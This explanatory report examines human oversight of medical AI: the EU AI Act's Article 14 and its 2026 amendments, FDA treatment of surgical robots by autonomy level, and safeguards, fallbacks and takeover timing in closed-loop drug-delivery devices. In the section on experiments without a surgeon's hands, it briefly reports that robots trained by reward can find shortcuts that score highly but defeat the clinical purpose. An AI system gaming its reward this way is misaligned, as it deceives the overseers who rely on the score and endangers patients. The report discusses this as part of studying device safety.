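*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes such testing as an open problem. The paper says it is difficult to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, and when they understand a system's limitations well enough. It adds that compliance tests are likely to be complex too.

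A harmonised standard would normally fill such a gap, because following it brings a presumption of conformity. In 2025 a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC was drafting one, prEN 18229-1, which covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Work on standards for the Act as a whole ran late, and the Council of the EU (2026) cited the delay among the reasons for amending the Act. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers postponed the requirements partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first.

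In the meantime, manufacturers can find suggested measures in official guides, such as the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. But following such a guide does not give them the presumption of conformity.

### Whether device law already requires oversight

Article 14 would add little for devices if the Medical Device Regulation already required the same things. Annex I of that regulation does contain rules on user control. When a device emits hazardous radiation for a medical purpose, the user must be able to control the emissions. A device that delivers energy or a substance must have a means of preventing or indicating dangerous amounts. Devices that monitor a patient's clinical parameters must have suitable alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of use errors, taking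 into account users' training and the conditions they work in.

A manufacturer that applied these rules carefully to stroke software might well produce a clear display and a way to dismiss alerts. The law firm Osborne Clarke goes somewhat further, arguing that the device regulations and their draft amendments contain key requirements on human oversight, among other subjects. But Annex I never mentions human oversight or automation bias, and it has no general requirement that a person be able to disregard, reverse or interrupt what a device does. The regulation does address user control, but it has no human oversight requirement of its own.

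The gap is wider for hospitals. The German Medical Association (2026) points out that the Medical Device Regulation has no concept of a deployer, so it contains none of the duties that the AI Act places on deployers. The Regulation's obligations fall mostly on manufacturers, importers and distributors, and it has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to give a competent overseer authority and support.

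### Two reforms with different results

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Products covered by the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by the laws in Section B, and these do not include Article 14 or Article 26.

The European Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to simplify device law would move medical devices, including laboratory tests, from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. AI devices would still fall within the Act's scope, but according to *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, they would no longer face its high-risk requirements. The Commission could still add specific rules later.

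Meanwhile, a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was amending the AI Act itself. In March 2026, compromise amendments from two European Parliament committees would have made the same move by deleting Section A, according to Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). In their provisional agreement of 7 May, Parliament and the Council exempted machinery but gave medical devices only a more limited mechanism for overlapping requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports.

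Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July. They postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027.

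The adopted mechanism, in a new paragraph of Article 2, requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which requirements it will limit and for which systems. It must do so in delegated acts (detailed rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it). It may limit a requirement only where a product law in Section A gives equivalent or higher protection, and the overall level of protection must not fall. The mechanism covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission could relax Article 14 for medical devices, although the lack of an equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation would make that hard to justify. It could not use this power to limit the hospital's duties, which are in Article 26.

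The December 2025 proposal is still pending and could change all of this. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws and calls on the Commission to propose rules for AI devices through delegated acts. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which negotiations with the Council can begin.

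The proposal would also change how software is classified, to move some programs into a lower class. Most programs that reached class I would not need assessment by a notified body and so would not be labelled high-risk. According to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*, however, few are likely to reach class I, even with the amendments in the committee's draft report.

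### Safeguard or duplication

The Commission argues for the move on the grounds that applying both laws in parallel "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation". The law firm Hogan Lovells warns of regulatory complexity and delayed market access under dual compliance in *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. The German industry association BVMed makes a similar case in its *Position paper AI Omnibus and MDR revision*, calling the move a clear way to prevent duplication.

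*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the most concrete version of the argument. It uses the example of an AI-enabled continuous glucose monitor, where the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device, so a second assessment of the AI component would repeat work without adding a meaningful safety check. This is persuasive for risk management and technical documentation, which device manufacturers already have to produce, but less so for oversight, where there is little for Article 14 to duplicate.

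MedTech Europe also maintains that AI devices would remain fully subject to the Act's relevant requirements, including human oversight. That would be true only if the Commission wrote those requirements into device law. The proposal would require the Commission to "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it adopts rules on AI devices, which would leave it room to weaken them. For machinery, by contrast, lawmakers obliged the Commission to add corresponding requirements by a fixed date.

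Doctors' organisations want to keep the duty. In its *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, asked lawmakers to delete the move. CPME argues that the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine the two sets of requirements, and that more guidance would help industry without a change in the law. If industry's problem is paperwork, this answers much of its complaint, but manufacturers would still have to meet and document every additional requirement.

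The German Medical Association argues that because physicians are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment, they must be able to oversee all of it, including any recommendation from a machine learning system, and cannot delegate this oversight to AI. If lawmakers do move devices to Section B, the association wants "take into account" replaced by "include", with explicit mention of human oversight and deployer duties. Without the mention of deployer duties, hospitals' duties as deployers would not carry over, because the Commission's proposed clause refers only to the part of the Act that contains Article 14, and those duties are in the next part. The health committee's call for oversight rules in health institutions appears to respond to this gap.

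Critics also worry about timing. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and their safe use, objects that safeguards would depend on future delegated acts, with no guarantee of when these would be adopted or what they would cover. The researcher Gilbert told Medical Device Network that Article 14's oversight requirements are "completely needed" for devices and should not be put on hold for long. Those requirements do not apply until August 2028, so patients would not lose any current protection. But if the move took effect and the Commission had not finished its rules by then, AI devices would be sold without any oversight requirement written for them. The German Medical Association therefore wants the move to wait until the replacement rules are in force.

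## The case for a surgeon who directs or approves each action

Article 14 of the AI Act lets a device act without prior approval, as long as someone can interrupt it. Most surgeons expect more control because a surgical robot's error can do permanent harm. While a doctor can dismiss a false stroke alert, bone that a cutter has ground away can't be put back. An interruption may come too late to prevent this, so the surgeon has to exercise her judgement before the cut. She can move the instruments herself, or approve a plan and watch the robot carry it out.

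A patient's body may also differ from what the surgical plan assumed. A scan taken a week earlier cannot show a vessel that starts to bleed halfway through the operation. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by an FDA official, Agler (2026) warns that autonomous systems may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy, changing conditions or an unexpected turn in the patient's state.

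Philip Chiu, who heads the medical faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, expects surgeons to keep responsibility and control, according to dnoticias.pt's *Cirurgia robótica avança com IA, mas médicos têm que continuar no controlo* (2026). He sees AI as an assistant that could automate some routine tasks. He judges a robot mainly by whether the surgeon at the console can concentrate on the operation and forget which system she is using. Chiu has a commercial link to surgical robots as clinical partner of Cornerstone Robotics, which makes one.

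### A surgical tool, "not actually a robot"

Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot, the longtime market leader, fits this view closely. The surgeon sits at a console that shows a three-dimensional picture of the inside of the body, and the instruments follow her hands. The robot performs no task automatically. In normal use she hardly needs a separate override, because the instruments stop when her hands stop.

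The FDA's terminology reflects the same idea. The agency avoids "surgical robot" and prefers "robotically-assisted surgical device". FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that such a device is "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". According to Lee and colleagues, the agency has promoted the term since 2015 to stress that every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, a discussion paper for a public workshop, defines the devices as enabling a surgeon to control and move instruments through small incisions.

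Manufacturers and doctors favored this approach at a two-day FDA meeting in 2015, where both groups urged the agency to regulate robotic surgery devices like any other surgical tool, according to The Gray Sheet's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015). Intuitive and the surgeons disagreed about who should lead training.

That disagreement matters because a tool's safety depends on the person using it. FDA makes sure that manufacturers run adequate training programmes, but it leaves the supervision and accreditation of physician training to manufacturers, hospitals and the profession. The agency surveyed 11 surgeons experienced with da Vinci and found that their training varied. A rule that relies on the surgeon's control therefore relies on others to ensure much of the surgeon's competence.

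The FDA's term fits some machines badly. In 2015 the agency cleared Think Surgical's TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches. When it later cleared Senhance, a console system for abdominal surgery, the FDA again wrote that the device was "not actually a robot". Lee and colleagues place Senhance at level 2 (task autonomy) and list automated camera control among its features.

More recent wording is looser. The FDA's September 2026 draft guidance on these devices covers systems under the direct control "or supervision" of a qualified practitioner, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*. A surgeon who watches a cutter at work is supervising it, but arguably not controlling it directly.

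### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

Few of the FDA-authorized surgical robots in one review did more than follow the surgeon's hands. Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's 510(k) and De Novo decisions from January 2015 to December 2023, along with its database of device identifiers. They screened 37,981 records, reviewed 6,445 reports in full and identified 49 distinct surgical robots. Of these, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. The FDA had cleared 44 through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo.

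The seven robots above level 1 do very different jobs.

| Robot | Level | First FDA clearance | What the machine does by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorPath GRX | 2 | 2012 | Makes set movements that help a doctor steer instruments by joystick during heart and vessel procedures |
| Senhance | 2 | 2017 | Controls the camera and identifies anatomical structures |
| AquaBeam | 2 | 2017 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a completed treatment map |
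| TMINI | 2 | 2023 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movement in a handheld tool for knee surgery |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | 2011 | Proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | 2011 | Tracks hair follicles and aligns the tool that harvests them |
| TSolution One | 3 | 2015 | Designs a plan for a joint replacement and mills the bone |

Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy in these records. The trend holds at level 2, where three of the four robots arrived in 2017 or later. There seems to be no such trend at level 3, which no new robot reached in the eight years after TSolution One. Think Surgical followed TSolution One with TMINI, a handheld tool that ranks one level lower. Manufacturers do not seem to be moving up the scale one level at a time.

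Only 19 of the 49 robots had supporting clinical data. The share was higher among the more autonomous robots: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. This is the pattern one would hope for, but it could be chance because so few robots were above level 1.

The evidence for Senhance is one example of such data. The manufacturer studied 150 patients who had gynaecological operations and compared their outcomes with published results from more than 8,000 operations with another robotic device. It also submitted results from 45 colorectal operations. The FDA concluded that Senhance was substantially equivalent to a da Vinci model. These data measure how patients fare when a surgeon operates with the device, but not how well the surgeon could step in if the device acted wrongly by itself.

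As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the autonomy level is also a poor guide to danger, because risk depends on the procedure. A level-3 robot that picks the wrong hair follicle does less harm than a level-1 robot that slips during heart surgery.

Their count is now out of date. Agler gives two later examples of devices that use machine learning. Moon Surgical's Maestro recognises the surgeon's instruments in the camera picture and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre. Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide marks where on the screen an instrument has left the view. Neither function cuts anything. If Maestro points the camera the wrong way, someone can point it back, although a surgeon who briefly loses sight of a blade could still do damage. Chiu would hand over roughly this sort of routine task.

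The FDA has so far treated every surgical robot as class II, the middle category of risk. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy may change this, and that a device once in class II may then need premarket approval. Lee and colleagues report similar speculation about future robots at levels 4 and 5. They add that a robot that makes its own clinical decisions might count as practising medicine, which in the United States is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

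### Milling bone, from plan to cut

The TSolution One robot cuts bone with a surgeon's approval but without her hands on the cutter. To fit an artificial hip, a surgeon has to hollow out the thigh bone so that the implant sits tightly. Before the operation, she reviews the software's plan and decides whether the robot should carry it out.

As *Surgery 4.0* describes for robots of this type, the surgeon next "registers" the anatomy, which means matching the plan to the position of the real bone on the table. If the registration is 3 mm off to one side, the robot will follow a perfect plan but make every cut 3 mm from where it belongs. Approving the plan does not prevent this error, so the surgeon has to check the match separately.

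Once milling starts, watching it helps only if the surgeon can stop the cutter, and stopping partway leaves a half-finished cavity. She would then have to check that the bone had not moved and resume milling, or finish the cavity with hand tools. In effect, she has three chances to prevent a wrong cut (the plan, the registration and the stop), and only the stop comes under time pressure.

Lee and colleagues place bone milling at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* places it at level 4. The gap seems to be wider for laser eye surgery. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. *Surgery 4.0* calls this level 4 as well. Lee and colleagues did not classify eye lasers, but under their definitions a surgeon who supplies the parameters for a preprogrammed task is working at level 2. They put AquaBeam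 at that level, and its waterjet also removes tissue without the surgeon guiding it by hand.

A regulator who wants to know whether a robot's judgement needs clinical proof would learn more from Lee and colleagues' rating, because it reflects who chose the plan. The *Surgery 4.0* rating reflects who does the cutting, so it is more useful to a theatre team that wants to know whether someone must stand ready to stop the machine.

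The difference would matter in practice if lawmakers tied legal duties to a level. "No level-4 robot has FDA clearance" and "level-4 surgery is already routine" can both be true under different definitions. A rule that required premarket approval at level 4 might therefore cover bone-milling robots that surgeons have used for years, or it might cover nothing on the market. It would be safer to base the rule on what a device does, for example "any device that removes tissue without a hand on the tool".

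### Stopping a robot inside a patient

The standard for industrial robots does not cover surgical robots, which have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77, for "robotically assisted surgical equipment". It supplements IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. Both cover basic safety, which is freedom from unacceptable physical hazards such as electric shock or crushing, and essential performance, which is the clinical functions whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk.

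Essential performance is the more important idea for override. A surgical arm may be holding an organ out of the way or gripping a vessel, and if it went limp the patient could bleed. The robot may therefore have to keep holding its position after a person has told it to stop. Even after a safe halt, someone still has to remove the instruments and finish the operation. Surgeons call it conversion when they give up the robotic or keyhole approach and continue by hand, often through a larger incision.

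The FDA's draft guidance deals with the control link between the surgeon and the instruments. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists it under 24 September 2026. According to Medmarc, it appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, more than 30 years after the first robotic operation in the United States. According to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026), the 50-page draft sets out criteria for subjects including system stability and latency, the control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. These criteria are not binding because they are guidance.

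Latency is the delay between the surgeon's movement and its visible effect. If she moves an instrument at 50 mm per second and the picture is a fifth of a second late, the instrument is already 10 mm beyond where she sees it. The delay also makes it harder to stop in time, because she notices a problem late and her command then takes time to arrive. How well a surgeon can control each movement depends on latency and stability.

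The draft does not cover autonomous robots or remote operation, although the FDA notes that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. Medmarc explains that the agency counts an operation as remote whenever the console is outside the operating room where the patient lies, even if it is in the next room. This distinction is sensible because a surgeon in the same room can leave the console and operate by hand, while a surgeon elsewhere must rely on other people to do so.

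An operation in Florida on 25 October 2026 shows how control can be divided between a remote surgeon and a team at the bedside. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجراحة عن بُعد*, the surgeon used the Toumai robot, made by the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot, to remove the prostate of a patient in a hospital about 56 km away. A doctor and a surgical team stayed beside the patient, ready to step in at once. The operation took 103 minutes and was part of a clinical study under an FDA investigational permit, which allows testing but not sale.

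Distance limits what the remote surgeon can do. Earlier research operations connected Florida with Luanda, the capital of Angola, some 11,000 km away. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so sending a command to Luanda and receiving the picture back takes at least 0.11 seconds, not counting computer processing. Over 56 km, the same round trip takes about half a thousandth of a second. Over short distances, a network that slows down or fails is a greater danger than the signal's travel time.

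Asharq Al-Awsat argues that the system must stay safe when the connection gets worse, and that control must pass quickly and clearly to the people at the bedside. That means testing backup connections in advance, training the local team to take over and recording the network's performance continuously. If the link fails, the surgeon who was directing every action can no longer finish the operation, so the local team must be able to. If remote surgery is safe only with such a team, one of the main arguments for it is weaker, because the places that need it most may be the least able to offer it. The newspaper cites a study which found that 1,180 US counties, home to 15.1 million people, have no registered general surgeon.

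Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with the agency's other guidance, and clarify what it expects from animal tests and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. In these requests, the groups do not dispute that a surgeon should be in charge. But cybersecurity affects whether she is, because an intruder who can alter or block her commands takes away her control, however good the rest of the design is. It would be fair to object to duplicate paperwork, but protecting the control link seems a poor place to save effort.

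The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the machines that the draft leaves out. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the aim is to learn from the experience of manufacturers, clinicians and patients to support the evaluation of benefits and risks. The agenda included terminology, technical questions and future policy. In August, another US health agency, ARPA-H, announced funding of up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

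### Experiments without a surgeon's hands

Researchers have already built robots that carry out parts of an operation alone. The best-known recent one is SRT-H, from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and colleagues at Stanford, who published their results in July 2025. According to HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*, SRT-H learned from videos of operations and performed one phase of a gallbladder removal, a sequence of 17 actions, without direct human guidance. It adjusted to what it saw, corrected its own movements, and succeeded in all eight trials.

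The researchers used animal tissue outside a living body. Such tissue does not bleed or breathe, and bleeding is one of the main things a surgeon has to deal with. They also ran only eight trials. A robot with a true success rate of 90% would complete all eight about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), and one with a true rate of 70% would do so about 6% of the time. The result shows that a robot can do the task, but not that it fails rarely enough to be used on a patient.

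An earlier robot, STAR, had a harder test in one respect, because it operated on a living animal. In work from 2022, it performed keyhole surgery on a pig's bowel under controlled conditions. But STAR needed more preparation than the later robot and was less able to adapt to changes in the tissue.

In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) reviewed 220 studies of robots that learn surgical tasks by trial and error, by imitation or with large general-purpose models. Their search ran to March 2026. The tasks include suctioning blood, cutting, pulling tissue aside and steering wires through vessels. Most of the work took place in simulation, and they found no case in which a robot trained by trial and error had operated autonomously on a living person.

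Skills that work in simulation do not always work on a real robot. In seven studies that tested the same skill in both settings, success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or the kind of evaluation that regulators expect. Shahid and colleagues also mention a problem specific to learning by reward, in which the robot finds a shortcut that earns a high score but defeats the clinical purpose.

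For now, this evidence favours surgeons who want to keep control. But the argument rests on a lack of proof, and good results from large trials in living patients would weaken it. The argument that cuts are irreversible would remain, but it would favour the robot if the robot made fewer wrong cuts than a surgeon.

### When approval becomes a formality

As a robot does more of the work, each approval covers more, and the surgeon has contributed less to what she approves. A surgeon who moves every instrument has to pay attention for the operation to proceed, but one who has accepted forty good plans in a row may barely read the next. At level 4, the robot would present one finished plan for her to accept or refuse. To refuse it for a good reason, she would have to work out at least part of an alternative, and the hospital bought the robot to save her that work.

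Agler lists automation bias among the risks of autonomy. Clinicians who interact less with the device may lose track of the patient's condition. The machine may also complete a mistaken action before anyone can interrupt it. Lee and colleagues accept that leaving the final decision to the surgeon may be adequate for today's robots, but doubt it will be enough for more autonomous ones.

Defenders of the surgeon's role answer that autonomy need not rise unchecked. Shahid and colleagues think designers should calibrate it and keep the surgeon in the loop. *Surgery 4.0* says the surgeon must keep final clinical authority at every stage, and supports this with explainable models, records of every action and thresholds at which a system is suspended automatically. Those measures would help, but a surgeon with full authority to refuse a plan may still not notice that she should.

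A stronger answer is that the value of the surgeon's approval depends on what she is approving. The plan for a hip replacement is complete before the operation begins. She can compare it with the scan at her desk, change it and think it over, and the robot will then follow it. Her approval can be real even though the robot does all the cutting. SRT-H chooses its movements as it goes, so a surgeon who told it to begin the next phase would be approving its general competence, because she would have no full plan to inspect.

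Designers could ask for the surgeon's approval more often. If SRT-H paused before each of its 17 actions and she took 20 seconds to check each one, the operation would last less than six minutes longer. That delay is acceptable, but 17 routine confirmations would probably teach her to approve actions without checking them. It makes more sense for the robot to ask only before steps that nobody can undo, such as a cut, and to move its camera or reposition an arm without asking. The manufacturer would have to identify the irreversible steps in advance.

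A manufacturer can measure whether approval protects patients. The share of operations in which a bad plan reaches the patient is the share of plans that are bad multiplied by the share of bad plans that surgeons miss. If a hypothetical robot proposes a bad plan 2% of the time and wary surgeons miss 10% of those plans, bad plans reach 0.2% of patients. If an improved version proposes a bad plan only 0.5% of the time, but surgeons have come to trust it and miss 70% of those plans, bad plans reach 0.35% of patients. Patients are then worse off, even though the robot proposes a quarter as many bad plans.

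Agler lists human factors testing, which studies how people use a device, among the ways to reduce the risks of autonomy. For a robot that relies on a surgeon's approval, such a test could mix flawed plans with sound ones and count how many of the flawed plans surgeons reject. A manufacturer needs this count as well as a measure of the robot's accuracy.

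## The case for devices that stay safe when nobody intervenes

A surgeon can approve a robot's cut because she is beside the patient when it happens. Many other treatments run for hours or days without someone constantly there to approve each action. A patient in intensive care may need a blood-pressure drug all night while the nurse also looks after someone else, and people with diabetes need insulin while they sleep. Designers of closed-loop devices therefore plan for something going wrong when nobody is watching.

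A patient whose blood pressure depends on an infusion can be harmed within minutes if the pump stops, but continuing may be just as dangerous if the sensor has failed. A stop button is therefore not enough, and the device itself has to detect the trouble, keep the treatment within tolerable limits for a while and hand over to a person in an orderly way. On this view, human override still matters, but the patient's safety should not depend on somebody using it quickly.

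*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews devices that automatically give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. When clinicians adjust these drugs by hand, they typically take more than two minutes to respond to a drop in pressure. Patients on norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, spend about half their treatment time outside the target range. These figures support automating the task, but they also suggest how long a patient might wait for help when the automation fails.

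### How a closed loop works

The sensor measures the patient, the control algorithm compares the reading with a target, and the actuator, such as a pump, changes the treatment. The sensor then measures how the patient's body responds, and the cycle repeats. The patient is therefore part of the loop and is its least predictable component.

One early vasopressor controller that Felippe and colleagues describe used a rule simple enough to work through by hand:

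rate = (10 − E) × 3 ml per hour

E is the percentage by which blood pressure is above the patient's baseline, so it is negative when the pressure is below baseline. At baseline the pump delivers 30 ml an hour. If the pressure drops 5% below baseline, the rate rises to 45 ml an hour, and if the pressure rises 10% above baseline, the pump stops. The designers capped the rate at 60 ml an hour, which the pump reaches when the pressure is 10% below baseline. At 25% below baseline the formula gives 105 ml an hour, but the pump stays at 60 and the controller can do no more for the patient.

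Delay makes blood pressure harder to control. An ordinary arm cuff in these systems gives one reading a minute, and a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to affect the pressure. A controller that reacts too strongly to an old reading can make the pressure swing repeatedly between too high and too low.

The sensor also often measures a stand-in for what the doctor cares about. In FDA's example, a device that gives oxygen to newborn babies is meant to control the oxygen level in their arterial blood, but it has to rely on a pulse oximeter, which estimates that level through the skin. If the oximeter reads three points too high, the controller will hold the reading on target while the baby's actual level is three points below it.

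### Safeguards from start to handover

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices draws heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing their controllers. IEC published the standard in 2007 and amended it in 2013 and 2020. The two documents cover much the same safeguards, described below in the order a patient would encounter them.

Before automatic treatment begins, the device should check that it has the information it needs about the patient and its own condition, known as its entrance criteria. For example, a sedation pump might block treatment until it has the patient's weight and a clean sensor signal.

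The FDA suggests several kinds of limits on what the device can deliver while the loop runs, including a maximum and minimum rate, a total over time and a limit on how fast the rate may change. They catch different errors. A pump that gives 2 mg an hour too much may never exceed its maximum rate, but after ten hours the patient has had 20 mg too much, and only a limit on the total would stop it. The device should also alert the user when it is close to the limit of what it can handle, for instance when it has delivered the maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

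Fallback modes vary by design. In the FDA's example, a sensor comes loose during a drug infusion, and the pump alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate. Engineers call this "open-loop" delivery because the treatment no longer responds to measurements. A fallback can also have several stages. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a design for networked devices in which a central supervisor regularly sends each device a list of modes. A device that loses contact works through the list and ends in a fail-safe mode. For example, a pump could hold its rate for a minute, then halve it, then stop.

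Keeping the loop running on the last good reading is riskier. Felippe and colleagues accept this for very short gaps but call it hazardous in a long dropout, because the stale value makes the patient look stable. The controller would keep responding to the patient's blood pressure from ten minutes earlier.

The FDA uses the term "exit criteria" for the information that a device gives the user when its automatic mode ends. To help the user take over, designers should consider the user's reaction time and training, and whether the necessary settings are within the user's reach. A pump that requires a supervisor's passcode before anyone can change the rate would fail on the last point.

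When a device returns to automatic mode, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that its limits still hold. If a nurse has given 20 mg by hand and the dose is not entered, the pump's running total will be 20 mg too low.

The device should also keep a log. The IEC standard requires manufacturers to provide a way to record the target, the controller's output, the measured variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. The FDA suggests adding mode switches, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervened. The intervention count is useful beyond accident investigations because it shows how much an automatic device still relies on people.

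### What the guidance requires

The FDA guidance is non-binding, so manufacturers decide which of its recommendations suit their device and justify the choice in their application. It recommends following the IEC standard or an equivalent method. IEC marked the standard for revision in January 2026.

European law classifies closed-loop devices more strictly. *Closed-loop systems*, a guide from the regulatory consultancy Johner Institute, says the Medical Device Regulation mentions these systems only once, in a rule that puts them in class III, the highest class. Insulin-dosing software like Control-IQ, which the FDA placed in class II, could therefore fall into class III in Europe. The rule's wording might also cover every ventilator and dialysis machine, though the consultancy doubts that lawmakers intended this. When the guide was written, the EU had harmonised IEC 60601-1-10 under its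 older device directives but not yet under the current regulation, so following the standard did not bring a presumption of conformity.

The FDA guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers of machine-learning controllers to consult it directly and to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the training data represent the intended patients. The IEC standard covers neural networks, but its general requirements for controllers date from 2007. According to the standard's introduction, classical methods of software validation may not be enough to show that risk is acceptable in every clinical condition.

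This gap matters less for some safeguards than for others. A maximum dose enforced by separate, simple software works the same way whether a formula or a neural network proposed the dose. But a fallback mode may never start if it depends on detecting that a learned controller has left the conditions it was trained for, because that point is much harder to define in advance.

### When a steady reading hides a worsening patient

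A closed-loop device can put a patient in danger even when it works perfectly. The FDA warns that such a device may stabilise a vital sign so well that the usual alarm never sounds. This effect, which engineers sometimes call masking, hides a decline that staff would have noticed without the device, either from the alarm or because they had to keep raising the dose.

Suppose a patient is bleeding internally, and without treatment her mean blood pressure would fall from 75 mmHg by 2 mmHg a minute. (The numbers are illustrative.) The monitor's alarm is set at 65, so it would sound after 5 minutes. A controller that can offset a fall of up to 40 mmHg by giving more vasopressor would hold the pressure at 75 for 20 minutes, until the pump reached its maximum rate. The pressure would then start to fall, and the alarm would sound after 25 minutes. By that time the patient would have lost five times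 as much blood, and the pump could not increase the dose any further.

The remedy is to monitor the treatment as well as the patient. The FDA recommends showing the current and past dose, with alarms where necessary. In the example, an alarm set at half the maximum dose would sound after 10 minutes, while the pressure still looked normal. It would also sound needlessly for patients who need a lot of the drug, so the manufacturer has to decide how many false alarms are worth 15 minutes of extra warning.

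Masking also makes it harder for a clinician to take over. If she has seen a steady 75 on the screen all evening, she has little reason to suspect bleeding, and she then has to take over at the worst moment. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, a paper on testing automatic fluid-delivery devices, reports concern that closed-loop control may give caregivers a false sense of security.

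### Taking over before the patient comes to harm

A fallback mode that relies on a person protects the patient only if everything that has to happen fits into the time before harm occurs:

detection + noticing + deciding + acting < time to harm

The device has to detect the fault, and somebody has to notice the alert, decide what to do and do it. The machinery standard ISO 13855 applies similar reasoning to a worker walking towards a robot, but it leaves out human decisions because they take too long, while closed-loop devices often have to depend on them.

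This example uses invented numbers. A pump gives a sedative in closed-loop mode at 10 mg a minute during a painful part of a procedure. The sensor fails just as the pain ends, when 4 mg a minute would be enough. The pump falls back to a fixed 10 mg a minute, so the patient gets 6 mg too much every minute. If her breathing becomes dangerously shallow at an excess of 30 mg, the time to harm is 30 ÷ 6 = 5 minutes.

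| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The pump confirms that the signal is gone and not just noisy | 1 min |
| The nurse, busy with other equipment, notices the alert | 2 min |
| She checks the patient and the dose history and decides | 1.5 min |
| She reaches the pump and changes the rate | 1 min |
| Total | 5.5 min |

She is half a minute too late. By then the pump has delivered 55 mg, which is 33 mg too much. None of the four steps looks careless, and a manufacturer that tested each one separately might have passed them all.

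A limit on the dose gives the nurse enough time to intervene without requiring a faster response. If the pump falls back to 6 mg a minute, the excess builds up at 2 mg a minute, and the time to harm rises from 5 to 15 minutes. After 5.5 minutes, the patient has received 33 mg, including 11 mg of excess, and the nurse still has more than nine minutes to prevent harm.

The designer could instead keep the fallback rate at 10 mg a minute but stop the pump after a total of 40 mg. The pump reaches that total after 4 minutes, when the patient has an excess of 24 mg, still below the danger level. The patient then uses up the excess at 4 mg a minute and begins to wake about 6 minutes later. The limit prevents the overdose but creates a new deadline at the 10-minute mark. Waking during a procedure is a serious problem, and if the drug were a vasopressor instead of a sedative, missing the second deadline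 could be as deadly as missing the first.

Real bodies do not clear drugs at a constant rate, so a manufacturer would need a model of the drug that accounts for this. It would also have to count "acting" as complete only when the correction takes effect. For norepinephrine, this adds the three to five minutes mentioned above, which would use up most or all of the five minutes in the example.

Detection can also take longer than expected. For devices that use an arm cuff, Felippe and colleagues recommend notifying the clinician when two readings in a row are missing. At one reading a minute, that rule alone delays the alert by about two minutes. Such failures are not rare. In the study of the earliest controller they describe, the team had to interrupt automatic treatment in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, mostly due to shivering.

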